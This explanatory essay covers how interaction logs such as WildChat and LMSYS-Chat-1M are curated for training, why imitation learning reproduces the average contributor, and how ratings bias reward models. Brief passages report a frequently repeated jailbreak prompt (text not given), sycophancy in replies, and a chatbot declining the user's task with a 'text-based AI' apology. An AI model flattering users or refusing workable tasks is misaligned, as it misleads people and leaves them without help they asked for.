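# Training models on user data: raw logs, curation and the pull toward typical behaviour

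## What interaction logs contain and what curation changes

An interaction log records what a person asked an AI system, what the system produced and how the person reacted. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants collect millions of these records, and some use them to train later models. They can use the logs more or less as collected, as raw data, though the law may still require a few removals. Or they can curate the logs first by selecting, weighting, labelling or rewriting records. The choice matters because most logged activity is ordinary, with routine requests, adequate answers and a lot of copying and pasting. A model that learns to reproduce the log learns that mixture, in which excellent answers are scarce. Researchers disagree about how much curation helps, and some of the evidence favours leaving the data alone.

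### Two records

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short record from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The user's prompt asks for a website as a PDF, and the answer lists steps for doing the conversion oneself. The user's follow-up, "Can you do that for me?", contains no rating, but it makes fairly plain that the user did not want a list of steps. The second answer opens with an apology and a reminder that the system is a text-based AI, and the user sends nothing more. That silence is an implicit signal, a trace of behaviour that nobody intended as feedback, and it is hard to interpret. The user may have followed the steps or, more likely, given up, but the record doesn't show which.

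A code editor records a different kind of interaction. Suppose a programmer types the name and arguments of a function that parses dates, and the assistant proposes eight lines for the body. The prompt is the code around the cursor, which the programmer didn't write as a request, and the answer is the eight lines. The programmer accepts them with a keystroke, rewrites two of them a minute later, runs the tests, and types "handle time zones too" into the side panel. The typed instruction is the follow-up. The keystroke, the two rewritten lines and the test results are implicit signals, and the model's developer can learn much more from them than from the silence at the end of the PDF chat. The developer must also make a decision that the chat didn't require, which is whether the model should learn from the eight lines as the assistant proposed them or as the programmer left them.

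### Copying the answer or scoring it

Imitation training takes the recorded answer as given and adjusts the model until it assigns that answer a high probability. Writing $x_i$ for the prompt in record $i$ (with any earlier conversation) and $y_i$ for the recorded answer, training raises

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Language-model developers call this supervised fine-tuning; people who work on robots and games call it behaviour cloning. Nothing in the sum depends on whether $y_i$ was any good. Every record counts once, so whatever contributors did most often dominates. (A contributor is any person or model whose behaviour appears in the data. In chat logs the contributor who wrote the answers is usually another model.)

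In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from a person, from an outcome such as a passing test, or from a second model that grades the answers. A log can supply the prompts, and users' follow-ups can inform the reward, without the model being trained to copy the recorded answers.

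Both methods raise the question of which part of the data a developer wants more of, and "tail" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Suppose each record in a log has a quality score based on a person's rating, an outcome or a model's estimate. The middle of the distribution is the behaviour most common among contributors, or their average performance, and the upper tail is the small share of records that score highest. The rare-content tail consists of subjects, languages, users and strategies that seldom appear, whatever their scores. A record can be in either tail without being in the other. For example, a clumsy answer in Yoruba about cassava blight has rare content but would score low.

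### WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected and released. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. About 59% of the conversations consist of a single exchange. English accounts for 53% of the turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, creative writing and writing help made up 62% of the English opening prompts and coding under 7%. A company selling a coding assistant would probably see a different mix. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in about 76% of conversations, so a model imitating the whole collection would mostly imitate the weaker of the two systems.

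A lot of the material is unpleasant or repetitive. At least one of two automatic toxicity detectors flagged 10.5% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.7%, so a filter would remove quite different conversations depending on which detector it used. One prompt written to make the chatbot drop its restrictions appeared 3,903 times, sent by just 211 users.

Suh and colleagues started with a public version of a dataset, which had 837,989 conversations and already excluded toxic ones. Removing exact duplicates left 826,319 conversations, and keeping only those in English left 474,405. They then dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the collection, because they believed users were pasting in formulas from elsewhere. This left 301,396. Exact duplicates made up only 1.4% of the initial collection, while copied templates made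 up more than a third of the English conversations. The researchers wanted to train a model to imitate users so that an assistant could practise on it, and boilerplate prompts are a particular problem for that purpose. Someone training an assistant directly might want to keep a few.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, grouped WildChat's English conversations by address and looked for identical 120-character stretches recurring across an account's messages. They removed 5,777 accounts as scripted, about 6% of the total, and kept 92,557. Only 16,573 of those had at least three conversations and more than 15 messages. The researchers also had a model list each user's apparent traits and measured how far apart users were on average, with higher scores meaning more variety. Unfiltered WildChat users scored 0.656, below two of the three synthetic datasets,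 partly because so many of the real users only talked about coding. A subset of 5,000 users scored 0.737, above all three. That high score is expected because the researchers picked the subset for diversity, but it shows that the logs did contain varied users among the many similar ones.

Heavy users also make logs more repetitive. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 people and found that 2,032 long-term users accounted for 59,017 of the sessions. These users settled on a small set of phrasings within a handful of sessions and kept reusing them across different tasks, so a million conversations contain far fewer than a million independent samples of how people ask for things.

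The larger successor, WildChat-4.8M, has worse data-quality problems. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period, and much of this traffic was apparently not conversation. One cleaning step removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, about 218 per address. Suh and colleagues' template filter cut the number of English conversations in this dataset from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

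The raw collection is still usable. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on WildChat conversations up to July 2023 without selecting for quality. The resulting model scored 6.35 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn test questions that GPT-4 graded out of 10. Meta's chat version of Llama-2 7B scored 6.26, and Vicuna, a model trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, scored 6.13. These gaps are small, and GPT-4 was the only grader. GPT-3.5, which wrote most of the answers the WildChat model was trained to imitate, scored much higher, at 7.94.

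### LMSYS-Chat-1M

The other much-used public collection is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which contains a million conversations with 25 models from about 210,000 IP addresses. Zheng and colleagues recorded them between April and August 2023 on the Vicuna demonstration page and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models side by side. Because of this setting, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models and adversarial and explicit prompts are overrepresented near the start. Coding and software make up the largest group of topics. Prompts average about 70 tokens (word fragments), compared with 296 in WildChat. Two of the 20 topic clusters that Zheng and colleagues found consist largely of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted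 in bulk.

Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, wrote the answers in 490,712 of the million conversations. GPT-4 wrote them in 7,304 and Claude 2 in 2,241. If the best models of that period wrote most of the best answers, those answers make up about 1% of the data, and a model trained to imitate all of it would learn mostly from weaker ones. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on two subsets. The version trained on 45,000 conversations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored 6.03 on MT-bench, and the version trained on 39,000 conversations from open models that users had voted for scored 5.86. They attributed the difference to the quality of the open models' answers. That is plausible, but the second subset also had less text, 19 million tokens against 33 million, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

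WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ in ways that topic counts miss. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell from the users' messages alone which of the two a conversation came from. It was right 78.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After they matched the collections on topic, task, type of follow-up and length, it was still right 74.9% of the time. They also put several collections through the same cleaning steps:

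| Collection | Records at start | English | After removing duplicates and templates | Share of English kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 837,989 | 473,246 | 285,771 | 60% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 766,545 | 415,087 | 54% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 | 1,672,053 | 225,212 | 13% |
| ShareGPT | 76,920 | 54,352 | 50,790 | 93% |

The figure for WildChat-4.8M is low partly because Suh and Chang also excluded everything it shares with WildChat-1M. Curation removes almost nothing from ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data. Its users had chosen conversations they thought worth sharing, which seems to have already filtered out much of what curation would remove.

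### Selection before anyone curates

Terms of service also determine which commercial logs can be used for training. OpenAI may use consumer conversations to improve its models unless the user opts out, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), and OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes the same opt-out. OpenAI has trained models on user data. Its documentation for o3 and o4-mini, two earlier reasoning models, lists information from users among the training sources, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Anthropic's human review of chats to improve its models covers users who have switched a setting on, Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

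Training logs usually leave out business customers and companies whose own software calls a model through an API (a programming interface), because standard commercial terms tend to exclude customer data from training unless the customer agrees otherwise. A law firm's contract reviews and a bank's internal code may therefore never enter the log, even though a lawyer's holiday planning on a personal account does. This reduces coverage, the range of situations the training data includes, and later filtering can't restore it because filters only remove data. Volunteers also skew the public collections. Suh and Chang note that WildChat-4.8M leans towards more engaged users than Microsoft's Bing Copilot had.

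### Project Lily

OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and critique the replies, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). The September 2026 article from the technology site 404 Media draws on internal documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. The reviewers do not see usernames, but Constantin adds that they can see a summary of the user's stored "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes indicates how the person has used the chatbot before and where they may live.

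Reviewers mostly score a reply's manner. Tech Times UK, summarising 404 Media's material, lists the criteria as whether the reply answers the prompt, stilted "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy (flattery or agreeing too readily). Replies must not claim to have a human life, as in "as a chef, I like to...". Reviewers flag obvious errors but do not otherwise grade accuracy. One reviewer complained that the rules keep changing and often conflict.

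OpenAI responded that it tries to strip personal information before the chats reach reviewers, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. The company's page for its Privacy Filter model says the tool can miss uncommon identifiers and redact too little when there is little context. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer. After the article was published, it pointed to a help page.

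It is unclear whether the scores are used for training or evaluation. Cox writes of contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, while Tech Times UK calls the same work evaluation. Neither account shows a score being used in a training run. If OpenAI only uses the scores to compare model versions, they would not change the training data, but using them as a reward or to select which records a model imitates would make a checklist mostly about tone part of the definition of a good answer.

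The scores may also be noisier than one would expect from experts. A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that agencies had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. One contractor doing this among hundreds of raters probably has little effect, but widespread use of AI by raters would be more serious because their errors would tend to run in the same direction.

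### Where curation can act

A small extension of the imitation formula shows what each kind of curation alters:

$$\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, c_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of a record and $c_i$ is an optional label. Consent and contract terms determine which records $i$ exist. With raw data, every $w_i$ is 1 and there are no labels. Filtering by language, toxicity, repetition or quality score sets some weights to 0. This can easily remove minority users along with the clutter, for example when a filter keeps only English. Removing duplicates also changes weights, since a conversation stored 4,000 times had 4,000 times the influence of one stored once. Softer schemes give good records more weight and poor ones less, without discarding any. Labelling leaves the weights unchanged and adds a $c_i$ such as "high quality", so that a user of the finished model can ask for answers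 of that kind.

Rewriting changes the answer, $y_i$. Zheng and colleagues suggested selecting good prompts from their entire collection of a million conversations and having a stronger model answer them again. The prompts still come from real users, and a developer who keeps all of them keeps the log's coverage, but the same prompt is now followed by a different answer, a change called a conditional shift. The same kind of shift exists between any two logs whose users talked to different models, so merging WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M would teach a model two ways of answering the same request, GPT-3.5's and Vicuna's, in proportion to how often each occurs.

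## How imitation training reproduces the average contributor

When a developer merges logs from any number of contributors, the model learns each one's way of answering in proportion to their share of the records. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, this mixing prevents an imitating model from doing better than its best contributor if it picks answers at random according to the probabilities it has learned. They also trained chess models that played better than anyone whose games were in the training data. The proof doesn't cover these models because they almost always picked the most likely move.

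### The mixture

Suppose $k$ contributors answer prompts, and write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that contributor $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For every record, chance selects one contributor, with equal odds, and the log stores that person's answer. With enough records, answer $y$ follows prompt $x$ in a share of cases equal to

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

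Imitation training raises the log-probability of the recorded answers. This is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log q(y \mid x)$ over the records, where $q$ is the model's own distribution. For a given prompt the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \bar f \log q \;=\; -\sum_y \bar f \log \bar f \;+\; \sum_y \bar f \log \frac{\bar f}{q}.$$

The first sum does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q = \bar f$. So the loss is lowest when the model matches the mixture of all contributors. If 30% of the recorded answers to a tax question contain the same mistake, the loss is lowest when the model makes that mistake 30% of the time. A model that was always right would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to answers in the log.

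### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best contributor

Now give each answer a reward $r(x,y)$. The model's expected reward on a prompt is

$$\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_y f_i(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is the mean of the contributors' own expected rewards. Averaging over many test prompts preserves this, and a mean can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. That is the whole proof of Proposition 1 in *Transcendence*. It works because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. The imitator ties with the best contributor only if all of them are equally good.

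The proposition assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. Real models have neither, and can easily perform worse than the mixture they imitate. For example, the Llama-2 model trained to imitate WildChat scored well below GPT-3.5, which generated most of its training examples. Training on logged answers can also make a model worse if it was already better than the average answer in the logs.

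The proof also assumes that all contributors face the same prompts and supply equal numbers of answers, which is rarely true of a log. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), a study of imitation in simulated robot control, gives each contributor a separate probability $p(i)$ of supplying a demonstration. The mixture then becomes $\sum_i p(i) f_i$. This is still an average, so it can't exceed the best contributor's score, but it moves towards whoever supplies the most. Suppose nine programmers write code that scores 7 points and a tenth writes code that scores 3. With equal shares, the imitator averages 6.6. If the weak programmer supplies 70% of the records, it averages 4.2.

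Heavy users have this effect in a code editor, where the log can store the code as the programmer left it. In a chat log, they mostly affect the prompts. The trained model gets extra practice on their questions, but the mix of answers depends on which models wrote the replies.

Researchers who build chess models routinely correct for unequal shares. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found that a year of raw games from Lichess, a free chess site, was skewed towards weak players. They removed games until each 100-point band of player ratings had roughly the same number. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that a later set of Lichess games was concentrated around the middle of the skill range, and re-sampled it so that all levels counted equally. Both teams in effect changed the shares $p(i)$, but their data remained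 a mixture of skill levels, and both also gave their models the players' ratings as an input.

Even with plain sampling, an imitator can outscore every contributor when contributors choose what to answer. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let each contributor's share of the records depend on the prompt, so that the mixture is $\sum_i g(i \mid x) f_i(y \mid x)$. Suppose a lawyer gets 80% of legal questions and 20% of medical questions right, a doctor does the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each of them scores 50%. If each supplies half the records in both fields, the imitator also scores 50%. But if each supplies 90% of the records in their own field, the imitator scores 74%.

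For two contributors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is $a$'s expected reward on prompt $x$. In words, whoever is better on a question has to be, on the whole, the one who answers it more often. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, pointed out that on some subjects the most talkative people are the least accurate, and gave conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples. An imitator would then do worse than the average person. If the doctor in the example wrote 90% of the legal answers and the lawyer 90% of the medical ones, the imitator would score 26%.

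### Temperature

Developers seldom sample from the learned distribution as it stands. They usually adjust it with a setting called temperature, $T$, which, in the form that Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give for language models, raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}.$$

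Sampling at temperature $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely answers more likely, and as $T$ approaches zero the model always gives the most common answer, as if the contributors had voted.

Suppose 10% of the recorded answers to a prompt are expert and score 10 points, 60% are ordinary and score 6, and 30% are poor and score 2. For simplicity, we can treat each grade as a single answer. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the shares, making them proportional to 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09.

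| Sampling | Expert (10) | Ordinary (6) | Poor (2) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 5.2 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2% | 78% | 20% | 5.3 |
| Always the commonest answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |

Halving the temperature raises the average score by a tenth of a point but removes nearly four fifths of the expert answers. The gain is small because losing expert answers cancels most of the benefit of having fewer poor ones. Always choosing the most common answer raises the average further, to 6, but the model then never gives an expert answer. The temperature formula doesn't use scores, so if the 60% had been the poor answers, always choosing the most common answer would have given an average of 2.

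Raising the temperature brings expert answers back. In this example it would even raise the average, to about 5.4 at temperature 2, but only because there are three possible answers. A real language model gives tiny probabilities to a vast number of bad continuations, and a higher temperature would raise those probabilities too.

Whether a score of 6 beats the contributors depends on how the answers are divided among them. If every contributor produces the same 10/60/30 mix, each one averages 5.2, and a model that always gives the ordinary answer beats them all. If instead a tenth of the contributors write only expert answers, those contributors average 10 and the model scores 4 points below them. The log is the same in both cases unless it records who wrote each answer.

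The result also depends on which answers count as the same. If the experts all give one correct figure while the ordinary answers scatter over a hundred different figures, each ordinary figure has a share of 0.6%, and the experts' 10% can win the vote. With essays, the formulaic ones probably win, since they repeat the same phrases while good essays differ from one another.

Even at low temperature, a language model can miss the most common answer because it applies temperature to one token at a time. Suppose 40 of every 100 recorded answers open with "No" and continue identically, while 60 open with "Yes" and split evenly between three continuations. The most common complete answer is the "No" one, at 40%. At near-zero temperature, a model picks "Yes" because it is the more common opening, then finishes with an answer that only 20% of the contributors gave. At temperature 0.5, it produces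 the "No" answer 31% of the time. Applying the same temperature to complete answers would produce it 57% of the time.

Karan and Du proved that the two procedures differ in general, and they built a sampler that approximates the one that works on complete answers. It starts with a draft, repeatedly regenerates the text from a random point onwards, and tends to keep whichever version is more probable under the model. On mathematics, coding and science questions, the sampler made three small models nearly as accurate on a single try as reinforcement learning did, and sometimes more accurate, with no further training. This is good evidence that a model's likeliest complete answers are often better than its typical ones, at least on questions with a correct answer. The sampler uses much more computation per answer, and it still depends on good answers already being likely.

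### Averaging steering angles

Lowering the temperature selects among answers that contributors gave. But when the output is a number, such as a steering angle or the force on a robot's joint, imitation training can produce an action that nobody took.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle. Half the recorded drivers steer left, which we can write as −1, and half steer right, +1. A developer trains a model to output one angle $a$ and penalises it by the squared difference from what each driver did. The expected loss is

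$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1.$$

The average squared error is lowest at $a = 0$, which means driving straight into the obstacle. The loss there is 1, compared with 2 for steering safely left or right. If 60% of drivers go left, the best angle under this loss is −0.2, which probably still hits the obstacle. In general, squared error makes the model predict the mean action. Absolute error would make it predict the median, which in the 60/40 case is a full left turn.

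A model that reproduced the mixture of drivers would be safe, since it would go left half the time and right half the time. Training with squared error loses the mixture because it is equivalent to fitting a single bell curve of fixed width, which can't have two peaks. A developer can avoid the problem by dividing the angles into bins and having the model predict a probability for each, or by letting the model output several bell curves. Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so they don't have this particular problem.

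Cunningham lists averaging numbers among the reasons an imitator can beat people, because the squared error of an average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the guesses. If drivers were estimating the distance to the obstacle, some would guess too high and others too low, and the mean would be closer than most of the guesses. Averaging is harmful in steering because the good actions lie on either side of a bad one.

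### The chess experiment

Chess moves are discrete, so only the way the model chooses among them matters. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used about a billion human games from Lichess, played between January and October 2023. They trained separate 50-million-parameter models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500 (higher ratings mean stronger players). The models learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without being shown the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

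To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. They had first rated these levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 on the Lichess scale. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The sampling temperatures ranged from 0.001, which almost always gives the most likely move, to 1.5.

Near zero temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, which put the first almost 500 points above the strongest players in its data. At temperature 1, neither model exceeded its cap, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the strongest players in its data at any temperature.

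The researchers then looked for the source of the improvement in 100 games the 1000-capped model had played against the weakest Stockfish. At each position, they compared the model's move at near-zero temperature with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. Near-zero temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Temperature made little difference in most positions, and much of the gain came from a few where it made a large difference. This fits a simple account in which weak amateur players make reasonable moves until a blunder ruins the game, but blunder in different ways. Each particular blunder then has a low probability, so sampling at near-zero temperature removes it.

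Suppose one player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder A, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder B. Both are wrong more often than right. In an equal mix of their moves, the right move appears 40% of the time and each blunder 30%, so a model that always picks the most common move is right every time.

The failure at 1500 is harder to explain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggested that stronger players' choices are less varied. On this view, a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated one with random errors added, so voting has fewer random errors to remove. They measured how widely players' moves were spread in common positions and found less spread at each higher rating cap. That supports the idea, but with only three data points. The measurement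 also covers mainly openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once. It is also possible that a small model playing from the written moves alone can't get much beyond 1500, whatever data it learns from. Two models trained on quite different data both ended up near that figure.

### What happens with stronger players

Chess models that are given the board position also show this pattern. Maia is a set of nine models, each trained to imitate Lichess players at one rating level from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each model plays above the level of the players it imitates, and compared Maia 1100 to "a committee of 1100-rated players".

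This advantage shrinks as the players get better. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that each successive Maia model improves by much less than the players it imitates. The strongest one appears clearly weaker than its players at all but the fastest time controls, even at low temperature. A Lichess blogger found that the 1100 and 1900 bots were within 200 rating points of each other, though the players they imitate are 800 points apart. Go models trained only to imitate top-level games had likewise not got past a middling expert standard on public servers as of 2021.

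Jacob and colleagues thought that strong players plan further ahead and that copying their moves doesn't reproduce the planning. They tested this by having the imitation models search 50 possible continuations before each move. With the search, Maia 1900 correctly predicted 54.3% of its players' moves, up from 53.2%. In both chess and Go, models using some settings of the search won more than 90% of games against the same model without it.

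Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found a similar result with Allie, a chess model that learned only from human games. Allie lost 75% of its games against people rated above 2400 when it was set to imitate a player rated 2500 and always chose its top move. When it used a search that spent more effort on positions where a person would think longer, it performed at 2528 against opponents rated about 2500. Allie learned both its choice of moves and its estimates of who was winning from the human games, so the data could support much stronger play than Allie achieved by picking the most common move. This is also some evidence that lack of variety doesn't fully explain why the other model stalled at 1500, since that model may have needed a few steps of lookahead.

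### Independent mistakes and shared ones

A majority vote helps when contributors are right more often than not and make mistakes independently. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each person is right only 40% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any other.

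Abreu and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated contributors who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had a random wrong belief about each of the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs written by these contributors. When 100 contributors each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly if it always chose its most likely answer. The wrong beliefs were spread over many alternatives, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. When the model sampled its answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

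Voting doesn't cancel out mistakes that people share. If everyone gets the same 30% of questions wrong in the same way, a vote of a thousand people is right 70% of the time, the same as each person alone. Voting can also lower accuracy, because a misconception that 60% of people hold becomes the answer 100% of the time.

Abreu and colleagues' remedy is for contributors to specialise, writing mostly about what they know. In their simulations, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each contributor knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough contributors and they kept to their subjects. But the simulations seem to have drawn each contributor's wrong beliefs independently, so they are a weak test of whether specialisation corrects a misconception that nearly everyone holds.

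Chat logs are poorly suited to averaging out mistakes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all of WildChat's answers, so taking the most common answer means sampling the same two models repeatedly. This can remove GPT-3.5's random slips, such as a wrong digit it would get right on most attempts, but not habits it shows nearly every time, such as listing instructions when the user wanted the work done. Code that thousands of programmers have corrected by hand is more promising because programmers who don't know each other make more varied mistakes, although they may all have accepted the same bad suggestion from an AI assistant.

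Rare skill is lost for a different reason. If one programmer in ten knows the elegant solution and six in ten write the same clumsy one, a model sampled at low temperature will produce the clumsy one, and more data of the same kind only makes that more certain. It can help to stop treating all contributors as equally worth copying. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) describes a method that infers each contributor's skill from the data. On Lichess endgames, this reduced the loss per move from the equivalent of 4.00 pawns with plain imitation to 3.27, though both are terrible chess.

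A model that behaves like a weak contributor may still have learned more than its behaviour suggests. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single chess model that takes the player's rating as an input and imitates play at that level. The researchers collected over a million positions in which the model blundered when set to a low rating and found the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and the rating setting made almost no difference to that accuracy. The researchers retrained only the final layer, 8.2% of the parameters, to output the best move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions the model had not trained on.

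The experiment with Maia-2 suggests that when a log contains some expert play, a model can retain what it learned from those games even while it imitates beginners. Recovering that knowledge took examples with the best move marked, which counts of how often people play each move don't provide. Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can pick up expert knowledge from weak players alone.

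## How ratings and clicks favour answers that most users find acceptable

Chat logs don't come with the best answer marked, unlike the chess positions that researchers used to retrain Maia-2. The cheapest substitute is users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or a choice between two answers. A developer can train a model to imitate only the best-rated answers, or can use the reactions to train a reward model, which predicts how people would react to a new answer. Both approaches favour answers that many people approve of, which aren't always the best ones.

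Suppose 90% of the people rating answers to a medical question are non-experts. They approve a plausible wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer, which is less reassuring, 60% of the time. The other 10% are experts, who approve the wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one 95% of the time. Overall approval is then

$$\text{wrong: } 0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 73\%, \qquad \text{correct: } 0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 63.5\%.$$

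The wrong answer wins, but the correct one would win if experts supplied more than about 19% of the ratings. Each expert would have to rate slightly more than twice as often as each non-expert, so the result depends heavily on who rates.

### Who rates and who stays silent

Hardly any users rate the answers they get. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of chatbot users who give ratings.

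The few users who rate answers tend to be delighted or, more often, annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe such ratings as "missing not at random", meaning that how likely a user is to leave a rating depends on what that rating would be. They cite a commercial system where 34% of ratings were positive but an estimated 83% of answers were good.

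Uneven response rates alone can produce a gap that large. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them leave a rating, as do 9.5% of the 1,700 dissatisfied users. The company receives 83 thumbs-up and about 162 thumbs-down. It would receive about the same numbers if only 3,400 users were satisfied and everyone had the same 2.45% chance of rating, so it cannot tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone.

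Morandi and Viswanathan found this problem when they simulated sparse ratings on a public dataset that GPT-4 had already scored. The raw average was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections without outside information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. A correction that started from rough knowledge of how often users rate, and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, was off by 4 to 13 points.

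For training, getting the average rating wrong matters less than ranking the answers wrongly. If dissatisfied users are nine times as likely to rate as satisfied users, whatever the answer, the best-liked answers still get the highest share of thumbs-up. The ranking can change when some groups rate less often than others. In the medical example, if experts rate only half as often as non-experts because they notice the error and close the window, the wrong answer's lead grows from 9.5 points to about 14.

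Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each user follow-up and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had ratings. The signal was negative in about 7% of turns and positive in only 1%. These signals can identify many of the assistant's failures, but they contain little information about which of its acceptable answers were excellent.

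### What a thumbs-up measures

A thumbs-up records that a user was satisfied at the time. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be happy with subtly wrong code, or frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand. The same applies to clicks, including the accepted edits that the code editor Cursor uses as a reward.

Yes-or-no ratings also do a poor job of separating good answers from excellent ones. Suppose 95% of users would approve a good answer and 96% an excellent one. Each answer would need about 3,400 ratings before that gap was twice its standard error. Most answers in a log have only one reader, so a reward model has to pool ratings across answers it represents similarly, and it may never learn what made the excellent one better.

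Mouse and eye movements may contain more detail than ratings and clicks. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* describes a study that recorded consenting users' mouse and eye movements as they read. Models trained to produce the kind of text that users pointed at received higher scores from human annotators and from a judge model. This is encouraging, but attention still measures what readers notice, and they can easily miss an error.

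### One score for people who disagree

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Each record holds two answers to the same prompt and a note of which one a person preferred. Training gives every answer a score $u$, chosen so that the probability of someone preferring $a$ to $b$ is as close as possible to

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

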